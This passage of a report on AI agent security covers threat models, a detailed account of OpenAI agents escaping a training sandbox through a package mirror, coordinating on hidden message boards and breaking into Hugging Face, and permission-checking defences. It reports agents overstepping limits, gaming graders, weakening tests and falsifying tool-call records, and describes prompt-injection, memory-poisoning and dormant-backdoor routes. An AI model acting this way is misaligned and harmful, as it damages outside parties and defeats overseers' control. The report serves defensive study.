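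Threats also differ in how quickly they take effect. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers by seven layers and four timescales, from attacks that act at once to those that build up over many sessions or sit in a model's weights. Only 9 of the 144 resulting classifications concerned the two slowest timescales in the upper layers (groups of agents, their suppliers and their governance). None of the benchmarks in the survey tested slow threats at any layer. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact counts are uncertain. Still, a team that takes its scenarios from published attacks will find few slow ones.

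*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines one kind of slow threat in detail. For example, a company's agents might share an add-on containing a hidden destructive rule. Months later, an ordinary-looking email could trigger the rule, and the agents would use permissions they already hold to delete data and backups. Serious damage requires a dormant rule, a trigger, authority to act, targets within reach, and a failure to recover. The rule can arrive before or after a product's release, or from another agent.

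Matsuoka looks for *cut sets*, which are combinations of controls that block all these routes. Scanning a model before installing it is not enough, because someone could plant the rule in the agent's memory afterwards. Checking each destructive action outside the model helps against every route, and so does keeping backups where the agents cannot alter them.

His model also covers spread between different kinds of agent. In an invented example, each compromised agent might pass the rule to an average of 0.6 agents of its own kind and 0.5 of another kind. Within either kind alone, the spread would die out because 0.6 is less than one. With both kinds connected, each compromised agent produces 1.1 more, and the spread grows. In Matsuoka's hypothetical example, the growth factor is 1.092, and controls on external connections and stored state reduce it to 0.381. He found no public case of the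 whole sequence up to 5 August 2026. Researchers have demonstrated the steps separately, but that does not show how likely they are to occur together.

### Does one method find more than another?

The most direct comparison is in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026). They studied AP2, a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments, and used MAESTRO to compile a catalogue of 48 threats. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol. Its 124 results fully covered 19 of the catalogued threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16, and they identified no threats outside the catalogue. Two outside annotators agreed, after settling one difference, that the 16 missed threats were genuine and distinct. STRIDE-GPT did worst on accountability, where it missed four of seven threats,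 even though STRIDE has a class for repudiation.

This is weak evidence that MAESTRO is better. The comparison used the MAESTRO catalogue as its reference, so STRIDE-GPT could do better only by finding threats outside it. Researchers had compiled the catalogue by studying the protocol in detail, while the STRIDE analysis was automatic and might have found more threats with further runs. A language model decided which threats matched, and the researchers checked only its positive matches by hand. A fair test would give similar teams the same system and the same amount of time.

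Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three methods designed for AI systems on one company's software, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which applied. The method based most closely on STRIDE covered three of the nine and missed prompt injection. The other two covered four, including prompt injection. None of the three identified supply-chain weaknesses or *excessive agency*, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe. A coding agent that installs packages and releases software has both problems. But the study covered only one system, relied on the researchers' own matching of threats to the list, and did not test MAESTRO or Schneider's method.

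Neither study measured whether a method prevents incidents. The best-supported advice is to combine approaches. When Aviv and colleagues built a scanner with three kinds of check, each kind found at least one planted threat that the other two missed. Together, the three found 14 of the 18 threats.

### OpenAI's threat models of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is mainly about theft. OpenAI described unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as "paramount" to protect, alongside its algorithmic secrets. Researchers needed approval from several people to reach the weights, and their access expired. The network allowed outgoing connections only to approved destinations. These controls are suited to stopping outside thieves, dishonest employees and people using stolen accounts. OpenAI also gave some higher-risk tasks extra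 separation from their host, so it had considered that code might misbehave, but it presented this separation as one measure among many.

In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes a new design that accounts for the possibility that a workload, a supporting service or a machine in the cluster may already be compromised, perhaps through an unknown flaw. The assets to protect now include outsiders' systems as well as OpenAI's own. The approved list is no longer enough, because an approved service can become an indirect route to other systems. OpenAI therefore wants to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits. It also warns that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into paths that reviewers miss when they assess each weakness separately. Schneider makes much the same objection to part-by-part reviews.

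OpenAI's thinking may have changed less than the contrast suggests, because the 2024 post is a short public overview that deliberately withholds some details, whereas the 2026 report follows a serious incident. At least one employee had described the newer threat before the incident. The Stack reports that Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a conference on 1 July 2026 that attacks on a sandbox could be "intentional or unintentional", and that an overzealous model might try to take full control of its machine. A week later, agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Bhardwaj recommended microVMs, which are small virtual machines, but OpenAI made them compulsory in the affected research environment only after the incident.

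### A worked example

Suppose a company that sells accounting software runs a coding agent to handle tickets filed by customers and employees. The agent reads a ticket, edits the code, installs any packages it needs from a public registry, and runs the tests. It then releases the new version using a *deployment token*, a credential that lets its holder put code into the live product.

A customer who can file a ticket now has an indirect route to the live product. A review that checks each part separately might still approve the design, because the ticket system checks logins, the connection to the registry is encrypted, and the token works for only one product. The table shows that route and five others.

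| Threat | Asset | Boundary | Adversary or cause | Scenario | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile ticket | Live product, customer data | Ticket system to agent | Anyone who can file a ticket | Text in a ticket leads the agent to release harmful code | Keep the token in a separate release service; a developer approves the actual code change |
| Malicious package | Source code, token | Registry to agent's computer | A package's author, or someone using the author's account | The package runs code that steals whatever the agent's computer holds | Install only reviewed versions; keep secrets off that computer; restrict egress |
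| Forbidden shortcut | Live product | Agent to release service | The agent, pursuing its task | The agent weakens a failing test so that it can close the ticket | Run release tests from a copy that the agent cannot edit |
| Poisoned memory | Later work | One session to the next | The author of an earlier ticket | A false note changes how the agent handles another customer's ticket | Record where each note came from; let notes expire; keep customers' notes apart |
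| Unclear responsibility | Audit record | Agent to code repository | Agent or employee | They share a login, so nobody can tell who made a harmful change | Give the agent its own identity; store logs beyond its reach |
| Harm to outsiders | Other companies' systems | Company network to internet | The agent, with unclear limits | While reproducing a fault, the agent alters real records at a customer's bank | Supply a test copy of the bank's service; block the real one |

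The most important decision here is to take the token away from the agent. The agent can still propose a release, but a separate service decides whether to carry it out. This slows the company down somewhat. If the agent completes 50 tickets a day, a developer must approve 50 changes and may start approving them without reading them. The company could require approval only for changes to payments, logins and customer data, and accept more risk elsewhere.

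An attack tree helps show how much each control contributes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter misses 15% of hostile tickets and the developer misses 10% of the harmful changes that follow. If the two failures are independent, 1.5% of hostile tickets succeed. They may not be independent, because a ticket that misleads the agent can also lead it to write a reassuring summary for the developer. If the developer reads only the summary, the success rate could be close to 15%, which is why the table specifies approval of the code itself.

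### Who is responsible for the controls?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members develop advanced models, divides responsibility among several groups. Model developers should anticipate how others will use their models and keep improving defences against prompt injection. Deployers, such as the accounting company, should isolate the agent, limit its access, monitor it, check its inputs and outputs, and keep logs where appropriate. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant or withdraw. Outside services an agent visits may be able to detect how much authority it has.

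The brief is vaguer about companies that supply tools and harnesses, which it names as a separate group but gives no specific duties when dividing up the work. This is surprising because the brief also lists compromised tools among the main ways to attack an agent. In the worked example, the harness supplier determines whether a setting in one project can switch off the approval rule, and the accounting company may have no way to check whether it can.

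Under this division, the deployer is responsible for most of the controls in the table. An industry body for model developers has an interest in that result, but the result is also reasonable, since only the accounting company can decide where to keep its token. The company should write a named owner beside each control and have that person test it. These tests should catch mistakes like the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access.

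### The same agent in a training sandbox

Every row of the table needs some revision if a developer is instead training a coding agent on similar tickets inside a sandbox. This setup has no live product or deployment token. One company may be the model's developer, deployer and user, although different teams and suppliers still build the parts.

| Threat | What changes in training | Change to the controls |
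|---|---|---|
| Hostile ticket | The developer chooses the tasks, so a hostile author is less likely; a broken or impossible task is the more common trigger | Check that each task has a permitted solution; reward the agent for reporting that it is stuck |
| Malicious package | The threat remains, and the agent may also attack the mirror that supplies the packages | Treat the mirror as exposed to hostile code; limit what it can reach |
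| Forbidden shortcut | The grader may reward the shortcut, which makes it more common | Keep answers and grading code out of reach; inspect suspiciously good results |
| Poisoned memory | One rollout leaves notes that another reads | Remove shared places where rollouts can write |
| Unclear responsibility | Many rollouts use the same credential | Give each rollout its own identity |
| Harm to outsiders | There are far more attempts, and nobody watches each one | Block outside connections by default; stop suspicious runs automatically |

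The threat from a malicious package changes least between the two settings, because its code is just as dangerous in either. The threat from a forbidden shortcut changes most, because a weakened test damages one release at the accounting company but can alter the model itself in training. The threat model for training therefore also needs to list the integrity of the trained model as an asset.

When OpenAI reviewed earlier training, it found a task in which an agent was asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. OpenAI had assumed that the agent could only send inputs to the original and observe the outputs. Instead, the agent gained direct access to the program and copied it exactly, and the grader rewarded the copy.

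The identity row also matters more in training than in deployment. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for its package mirror. A deployment token shared by two developers would be a smaller problem, because responders could question both of them.

### Rare events at training scale

The accounting company can reasonably accept some very unlikely threats, but a developer running a large training cluster can accept fewer of them. A short formula shows how large the difference is.

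Let *p* be the probability that a single rollout escapes its sandbox. The probability that it doesn't is 1 − *p*. For *n* independent rollouts, the probability that none escapes is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* were one in a million and the accounting company's agent handled 50 tickets every day, it would complete 18,250 in a year, and the probability that at least one led to an escape would be about 1.8%. For three million training rollouts, the probability would be about 95%. This value of *p* is invented, but the number of rollouts is realistic, since OpenAI's review after the July incident covered millions of them.

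Ordinary testing gives little reassurance about events this rare. If a developer ran 10,000 test rollouts without an escape, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* was below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 900 escapes in three million rollouts. The developer would need about three million tests without an escape to lower the limit to one in a million, and would have to start again whenever the model or the sandbox changed significantly.

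Real rollouts are not independent, because they share a model, tasks and services. The formula can therefore overestimate the probability of at least one escape. If there were a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that affected every rollout together, the probability of any escape would be only one in a million, but an escape would involve the whole cluster. Rewards for escaping and notes passed between rollouts can also raise *p* during a run.

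The developer should still try to lower *p*, but it can't count on making *p* small enough, so it also has to limit what an agent can reach after an escape. In the sandbox above, the team would assume that one rollout already controls the package mirror and list every system and credential the mirror can reach.

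## What happened when OpenAI's test environment became the origin of an attack?

OpenAI's agents gained administrative control of Artifactory, the company's package mirror, three times in under four weeks during the summer of 2026. Agents that had no internet connection of their own used the mirror to reach the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

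Most of what follows comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Notes on a package server

OpenAI's agents wrote their first known file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, the agent with the impossible spreadsheet exercise tried to make the server fetch the missing Google Drive files. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have a copy and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

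Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. According to OpenAI, the login that its workloads shared for installing packages also let the agents write files, so they could do this without breaking anything.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them, partly by using information from the message board. On the same day, agents in a separate workload that had some web access found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but its agents were using strangers' Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it. An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around late May.

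All of this happened during training, where success is rewarded. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behaviour developed from legitimate exercises in which agents work together and exchange messages through an official tool.

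On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing machines across the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic brought the server down late on 4 July.

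### The restart

The outage led responders to look more closely, and on 5 July they found an unauthorised administrator account and code that agents had installed on the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they also removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked known vulnerable routes, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The replacement server started empty, so the old message board disappeared. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

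Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents regained internet access. By that evening they also had new message boards that used other features of the server. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible and was looking for ideas. It was unaware of a different board that other agents had set up about five hours earlier. Wijk and colleagues found that within three hours of the main board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

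OpenAI had repaired the server but had not changed the model. The main model involved had been trained during the weeks when agents could use both the first board and the internet, and the repair would not have made it less inclined to look for them again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents based on several models. About 1,200 of them used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

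On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, a Saturday, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's software disclose production secrets. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on a Hugging Face *worker*, a machine that processes datasets. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one worker to having administrative access across several clusters.

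By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 workers. They also copied four private code repositories, took some private data, and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They proposed a change to one private repository, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

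Many agents recognised that this was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, although by then the group was using a computer it had broken into. Among roughly 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of the agents did.

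At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they could not find out why. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this cannot have been a response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### How OpenAI found out

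Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, said it did not know which model was involved, and said it had contacted law enforcement. Its anomaly-detection software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the compromise.

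Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and advises other companies to have such a model ready in advance.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory. Agents running on a different internal model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's cache. They used these to regain administrator access, then took over a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI treats this incident as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but the alert it triggered started the investigation.

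On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after its agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's machines and more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June.

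### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed more reasoning. The two effects are hard to separate, because an agent that cannot solve its task keeps working and so has more time to explore its surroundings.

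The 198 tasks are not necessarily the impossible ones. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. If so, OpenAI had accepted answers to at least 70 tasks that cannot be solved as intended. This is possible because its version of the test, unlike the public one, did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. The creators' estimate may also be too high.

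Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on how the flag was obtained, and they believed that OpenAI used it. They spent the following days looking for a way to fool this check, which OpenAI was not using. OpenAI concludes that the whole effort did not improve their scores.

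A stricter grader would therefore not have removed the motive, because the agents already believed they had a stricter grader. An accepted way to report that a task seemed impossible, and a limit on the time they could spend on it, would probably have helped more.

### The assumptions that failed

Before the incident, OpenAI had set up its containers so that they could not connect directly to the internet. It also had monitoring, which worked on several occasions. But the design depended on five assumptions that turned out to be false.

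| Assumption | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A supporting service is safe | Agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory | They could tamper with software that other workloads used |
| Many workloads can share one credential | The login for installing packages could also write files | Any run could leave notes for the others, and agents used the login to obtain administrator access |
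| No direct internet connection means no internet | Artifactory could reach the internet and made requests for agents | Agents in a closed environment attacked outside companies |
| Runs are separate | Each run had its own container, but they all used the same server | Agents pooled credentials, tools and discoveries |
| Responders will understand what an alert means | Staff identified the activity on 27 June and let it continue | Agents kept control of the server for another week |

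The first four all involve the same server, so the controls were much less independent than they would have looked on a diagram. In early July, OpenAI fixed the shared login and one known flaw, but agents soon found other flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes for the repaired version credit OpenAI with eight separate vulnerabilities. When a program has that many undiscovered flaws, blocking each one after an agent has used it is not enough.

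In July, agents put other workloads at risk by replacing a trusted test image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had loaded the replacement. If one had, the agents' code could have run inside a container that had never had contact with the message board.

The assumption that runs were separate failed in a way that a threat model could easily miss. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, which goes much further than the self-interested information sharing an analyst might expect. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. Other agents acted as recruiters and pressed agents with little budget left to try experiments that might end their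 runs. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

The failure to respond was organisational. The staff who handled the June alert had correctly identified the message board, and another team had seen it in May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about the board or realise how significant the communication was. Hacking alerts may also be easy to dismiss when they come from a test that involves hacking.

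OpenAI says it has since deployed monitoring of agents' reasoning that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, and nobody stopped it in June.

### Disputed points

In its July statement, OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. But the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They judged this to be the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents they examined from those that joined during the busiest hour, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. They used an AI model to classify the motives and did not have time to check the results carefully.

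OpenAI moved closer to this view in August. It still named the search for solutions as a main cause, but acknowledged that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the grader. This matters in practice because a team that protects only the systems that store answers would overlook those that might reveal how the grading works.

The accounts conflict more sharply over whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls. In these calls, either the command in the transcript was not the one that ran or the output was not genuine. All the cases they found were small tests, and they found no agent that had succeeded in changing earlier entries.

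Both statements could be true if OpenAI means only that no agent altered a log after it was written. That would be limited reassurance, because an accurate log of a false output can still mislead a monitor. The investigators published their report before seeing OpenAI's, so they could not respond to its claim.

Critics also dispute that this was a cybersecurity test that got out of hand. A commentary carried in OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that models in training, which didn't have the excuse of a cyber evaluation, built a message board to share ways to hack and cheat, and that OpenAI trained them on that basis. OpenAI's chronology largely supports this, since the first notes came from agents looking for ordinary missing files.

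OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, unusual persistence, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. That fairly describes the attack on Hugging Face, the only intrusion of its scale that OpenAI has reported, but not the events that led up to it. Agents built message boards in May and again in July after OpenAI had wiped the first one, and they reached the internet both times. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

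OpenAI's openness was also disputed. It first described the test environment as "highly isolated", and only later disclosed that agents had been getting out of their sandboxes since May. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

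The August report is unusually detailed and includes several facts that embarrass OpenAI. The outside investigation adds a good deal, but it was not a full audit. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company to examine seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the later takeover of OpenAI's cluster and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by the investigators' estimate.

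They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had lied. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, which may have made its analysis too favourable to them.

### What can be learned from one incident

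The incident shows that agents can get out of a sandbox with no direct internet connection and break into a well-known company without anyone telling them to. It does not show how often this would happen elsewhere. The 700 agents that took part were reading one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent, and for estimating a rate they are closer to one event than to 700.

It is also hard to say which cause mattered most, because the impossible tasks, the persistent model, the shared server and the reduced safeguards were all present at once. OpenAI's later experiments with its production harness and instructions suggest that the stripped-down test setup mattered a great deal, but OpenAI describes those results as preliminary. GPT-5.6 Sol's small share of the attackers is not good evidence that it is safer than the internal model unless we know how many agents of each kind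 OpenAI launched.

The attack's coordinators stopped for an unexplained reason less than ten hours after the first command ran on a Hugging Face worker, and nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone otherwise. The seven questions did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and Wijk and colleagues could not test this themselves because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use.

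## How can least privilege be applied to a program that chooses its own actions?

Least privilege is easiest to apply when someone can list a program's needs in advance. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does, chooses a fixed set of permissions for it, and shows them to the user. An agent has no fixed function. Its user types a request in ordinary language, and the request may be vague or change halfway through.

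Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with the GitLab comment described earlier. For that request, the agent only needs to open issue 745 and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. The system has to work out the new permissions when the agent may already have read text written by strangers. Wiping the agent's context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

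*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. Every action goes through a checker that the model cannot bypass or alter. The main designs differ mostly in which rules the checker applies.

### Checking each tool call

Progent is a checker that sits between an agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy as a list of rules, each of which names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the *arguments*, the details that the model fills in, such as a recipient or an amount. A check runs as follows:

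1. The model proposes a call, such as sending a particular message to a particular address.
2. The checker picks out the rules for that tool.
3. It tries the "forbid" rules first and blocks the call if one of them applies.
4. It then tries the "allow" rules. If one applies, the call goes ahead unchanged.
5. If no rule applies, the checker blocks the call.
6. After a block, the checker stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

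No language model takes part in these steps, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer.

According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the common agent frameworks it audited control which tools an agent can use but do not, by default, authorise each call. An agent with an email tool can therefore write to anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should also cover whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent may use, how much of the output returns to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

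Checking a call's arguments is useful only if they show what the call will do. An email address usually does, but a shell command can start almost any program. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code once let the agent run a network diagnostic command without approval. Its designers had treated the command as harmless, but it could be used to send secrets out of the developer's computer. The operating system therefore also needs to confine a coding agent.

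Someone also has to write the policy. A person can do it for an agent with one narrow job but cannot foresee every request to a general assistant. An organisation can instead label its tools once and apply fixed rules to every task, or have a language model read each request and write a policy for it. Using a model saves work, but models make mistakes. It helps to set limits early. CapScope, a coding-agent harness described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets an upper limit on authority for the whole task before any text from the code repository is available, and sub-agents can receive authority only from within that limit.

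### A policy for booking travel

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Find Ana's email about the Lisbon meeting, book me a return flight for up to €400, and send her the itinerary." A policy for this request might look like this:

| Tool | Permitted calls |
|---|---|
| Search and read email | Messages from Ana |
| Search flights | Return flights between the user's home airport and Lisbon |
| Book flight | Same route, the user as the only passenger, price up to €400 |
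| Send email | Ana as the only recipient |
| Everything else | None |

If a message contains hostile instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, the checker blocks the call because the stranger isn't Ana. Once the agent has read the meeting dates, the policy can become stricter and permit only flights that fit them. If Ana's email also mentions a hotel, the agent needs a new permission, and the user has to decide whether to grant it.

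The policy can still permit an expensive mistake. Suppose the airline's website takes the payment but reports an error, so the agent keeps trying and buys five tickets at €390 each. Every call meets the conditions in the table, but the user has paid €1,950. No attacker is involved, and a stricter price limit would only reduce the damage. The policy needs to withdraw the booking permission after the first attempt, at least until someone has checked whether it worked.

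A private message can leak in a similar way. If the user can't remember who wrote about the meeting and lets the agent read all recent mail, the agent might read a confidential salary letter and then quote it to Ana. The user has permitted both reading the letter and writing to Ana, and the rule for sending email checks the recipient but not where the text came from.

### Progent: a model writes the policy

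Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the result, which could contain hostile text. If it decides a change may be needed, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

A program called an SMT solver, which settles questions of formal logic, compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that the old policy *P* allows, and *A*(*P′*) is the set that the new one allows, the solver checks whether

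*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent adopts a policy change automatically if the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other change needs approval. In the travel example, Progent would add the meeting dates automatically, but adding a hotel booking would need approval. Permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if hostile text has misled the model that proposes the changes.

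Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

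The improvement came from the model's ability to write sensible policies, not from the solver's guarantee. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every proposed expansion, so the solver had nothing to block. Even a policy written at the start and never updated reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the figure was 0%, but the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious address.

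Progent's developers also tried attacks designed for it, including text that told the policy-writing model to allow all tools and an automated search for effective wording. These raised the attack success rate only marginally, even though every policy expansion took effect. That is encouraging, but the developers chose the attacks themselves. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism to loosen a policy. The solver would detect the loosening, but someone would still have to refuse the change.

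Progent has two limits that matter for the travel agent. It assumes that the user's own request is harmless, although people often paste emails and web pages into their requests. Shi and colleagues also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. No rule about tools would stop these attacks, because the agent has permission to book either hotel.

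Progent also helps less when the model itself is better at resisting hostile text. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without any defence and 0.5% of the time with Progent.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of permissions

Many services already group their operations into *scopes*, bundles of permissions that a user can grant to another application through the OAuth standard. One Gmail scope might allow reading messages, while another also allows deleting them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes to work out the smallest set of permissions an agent needs to carry out its plan.

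This is harder than choosing the narrowest scope for each operation, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, an application can get access to 24 of the 37 operations in more than one way. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the agent receives scope *v* and 0 if it does not. MiniScope minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that the chosen scopes cover every planned call. The cost of a scope depends on how many operations it allows.

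The result is minimal only by that measure. In an invented example, two narrow scopes each allow four operations, three of which they share, and a broader scope allows six, including all those in the narrow scopes. If cost is a simple count of each scope's operations, the narrow pair costs 4 + 4 = 8, although it allows only five distinct operations. MiniScope will therefore choose the broader scope at a cost of 6, even though it allows more. Two sets can also have the same cost while exposing different data. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their best answer is unique. MiniScope accepts other cost models, so a company could give sensitive operations a higher cost, but someone would have to choose the values.

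Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector asked for permissions covering 50 operations but needed only 32. It could modify and delete messages, although its interface advertised only reading. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

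The MiniScope experiments measured the size of the grants, the delay and the number of prompts to the user, but not how many attacks MiniScope stops. MiniScope added 1–6% to running time. When language models chose the permissions themselves, they often chose more than MiniScope did, especially for services with many overlapping scopes. That comparison favours MiniScope, because its own choices served as the standard.

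An attacker can adapt by staying within a granted scope. For the Lisbon trip, MiniScope could grant permission to send email but could not limit the recipients to Ana. It would stop an attempt to delete the inbox but not a message to a stranger. Zhu and colleagues chose broad permissions because they feared that people asked to approve every detail would stop reading the requests.

### Mandatory access control: fixed rules about where data has been

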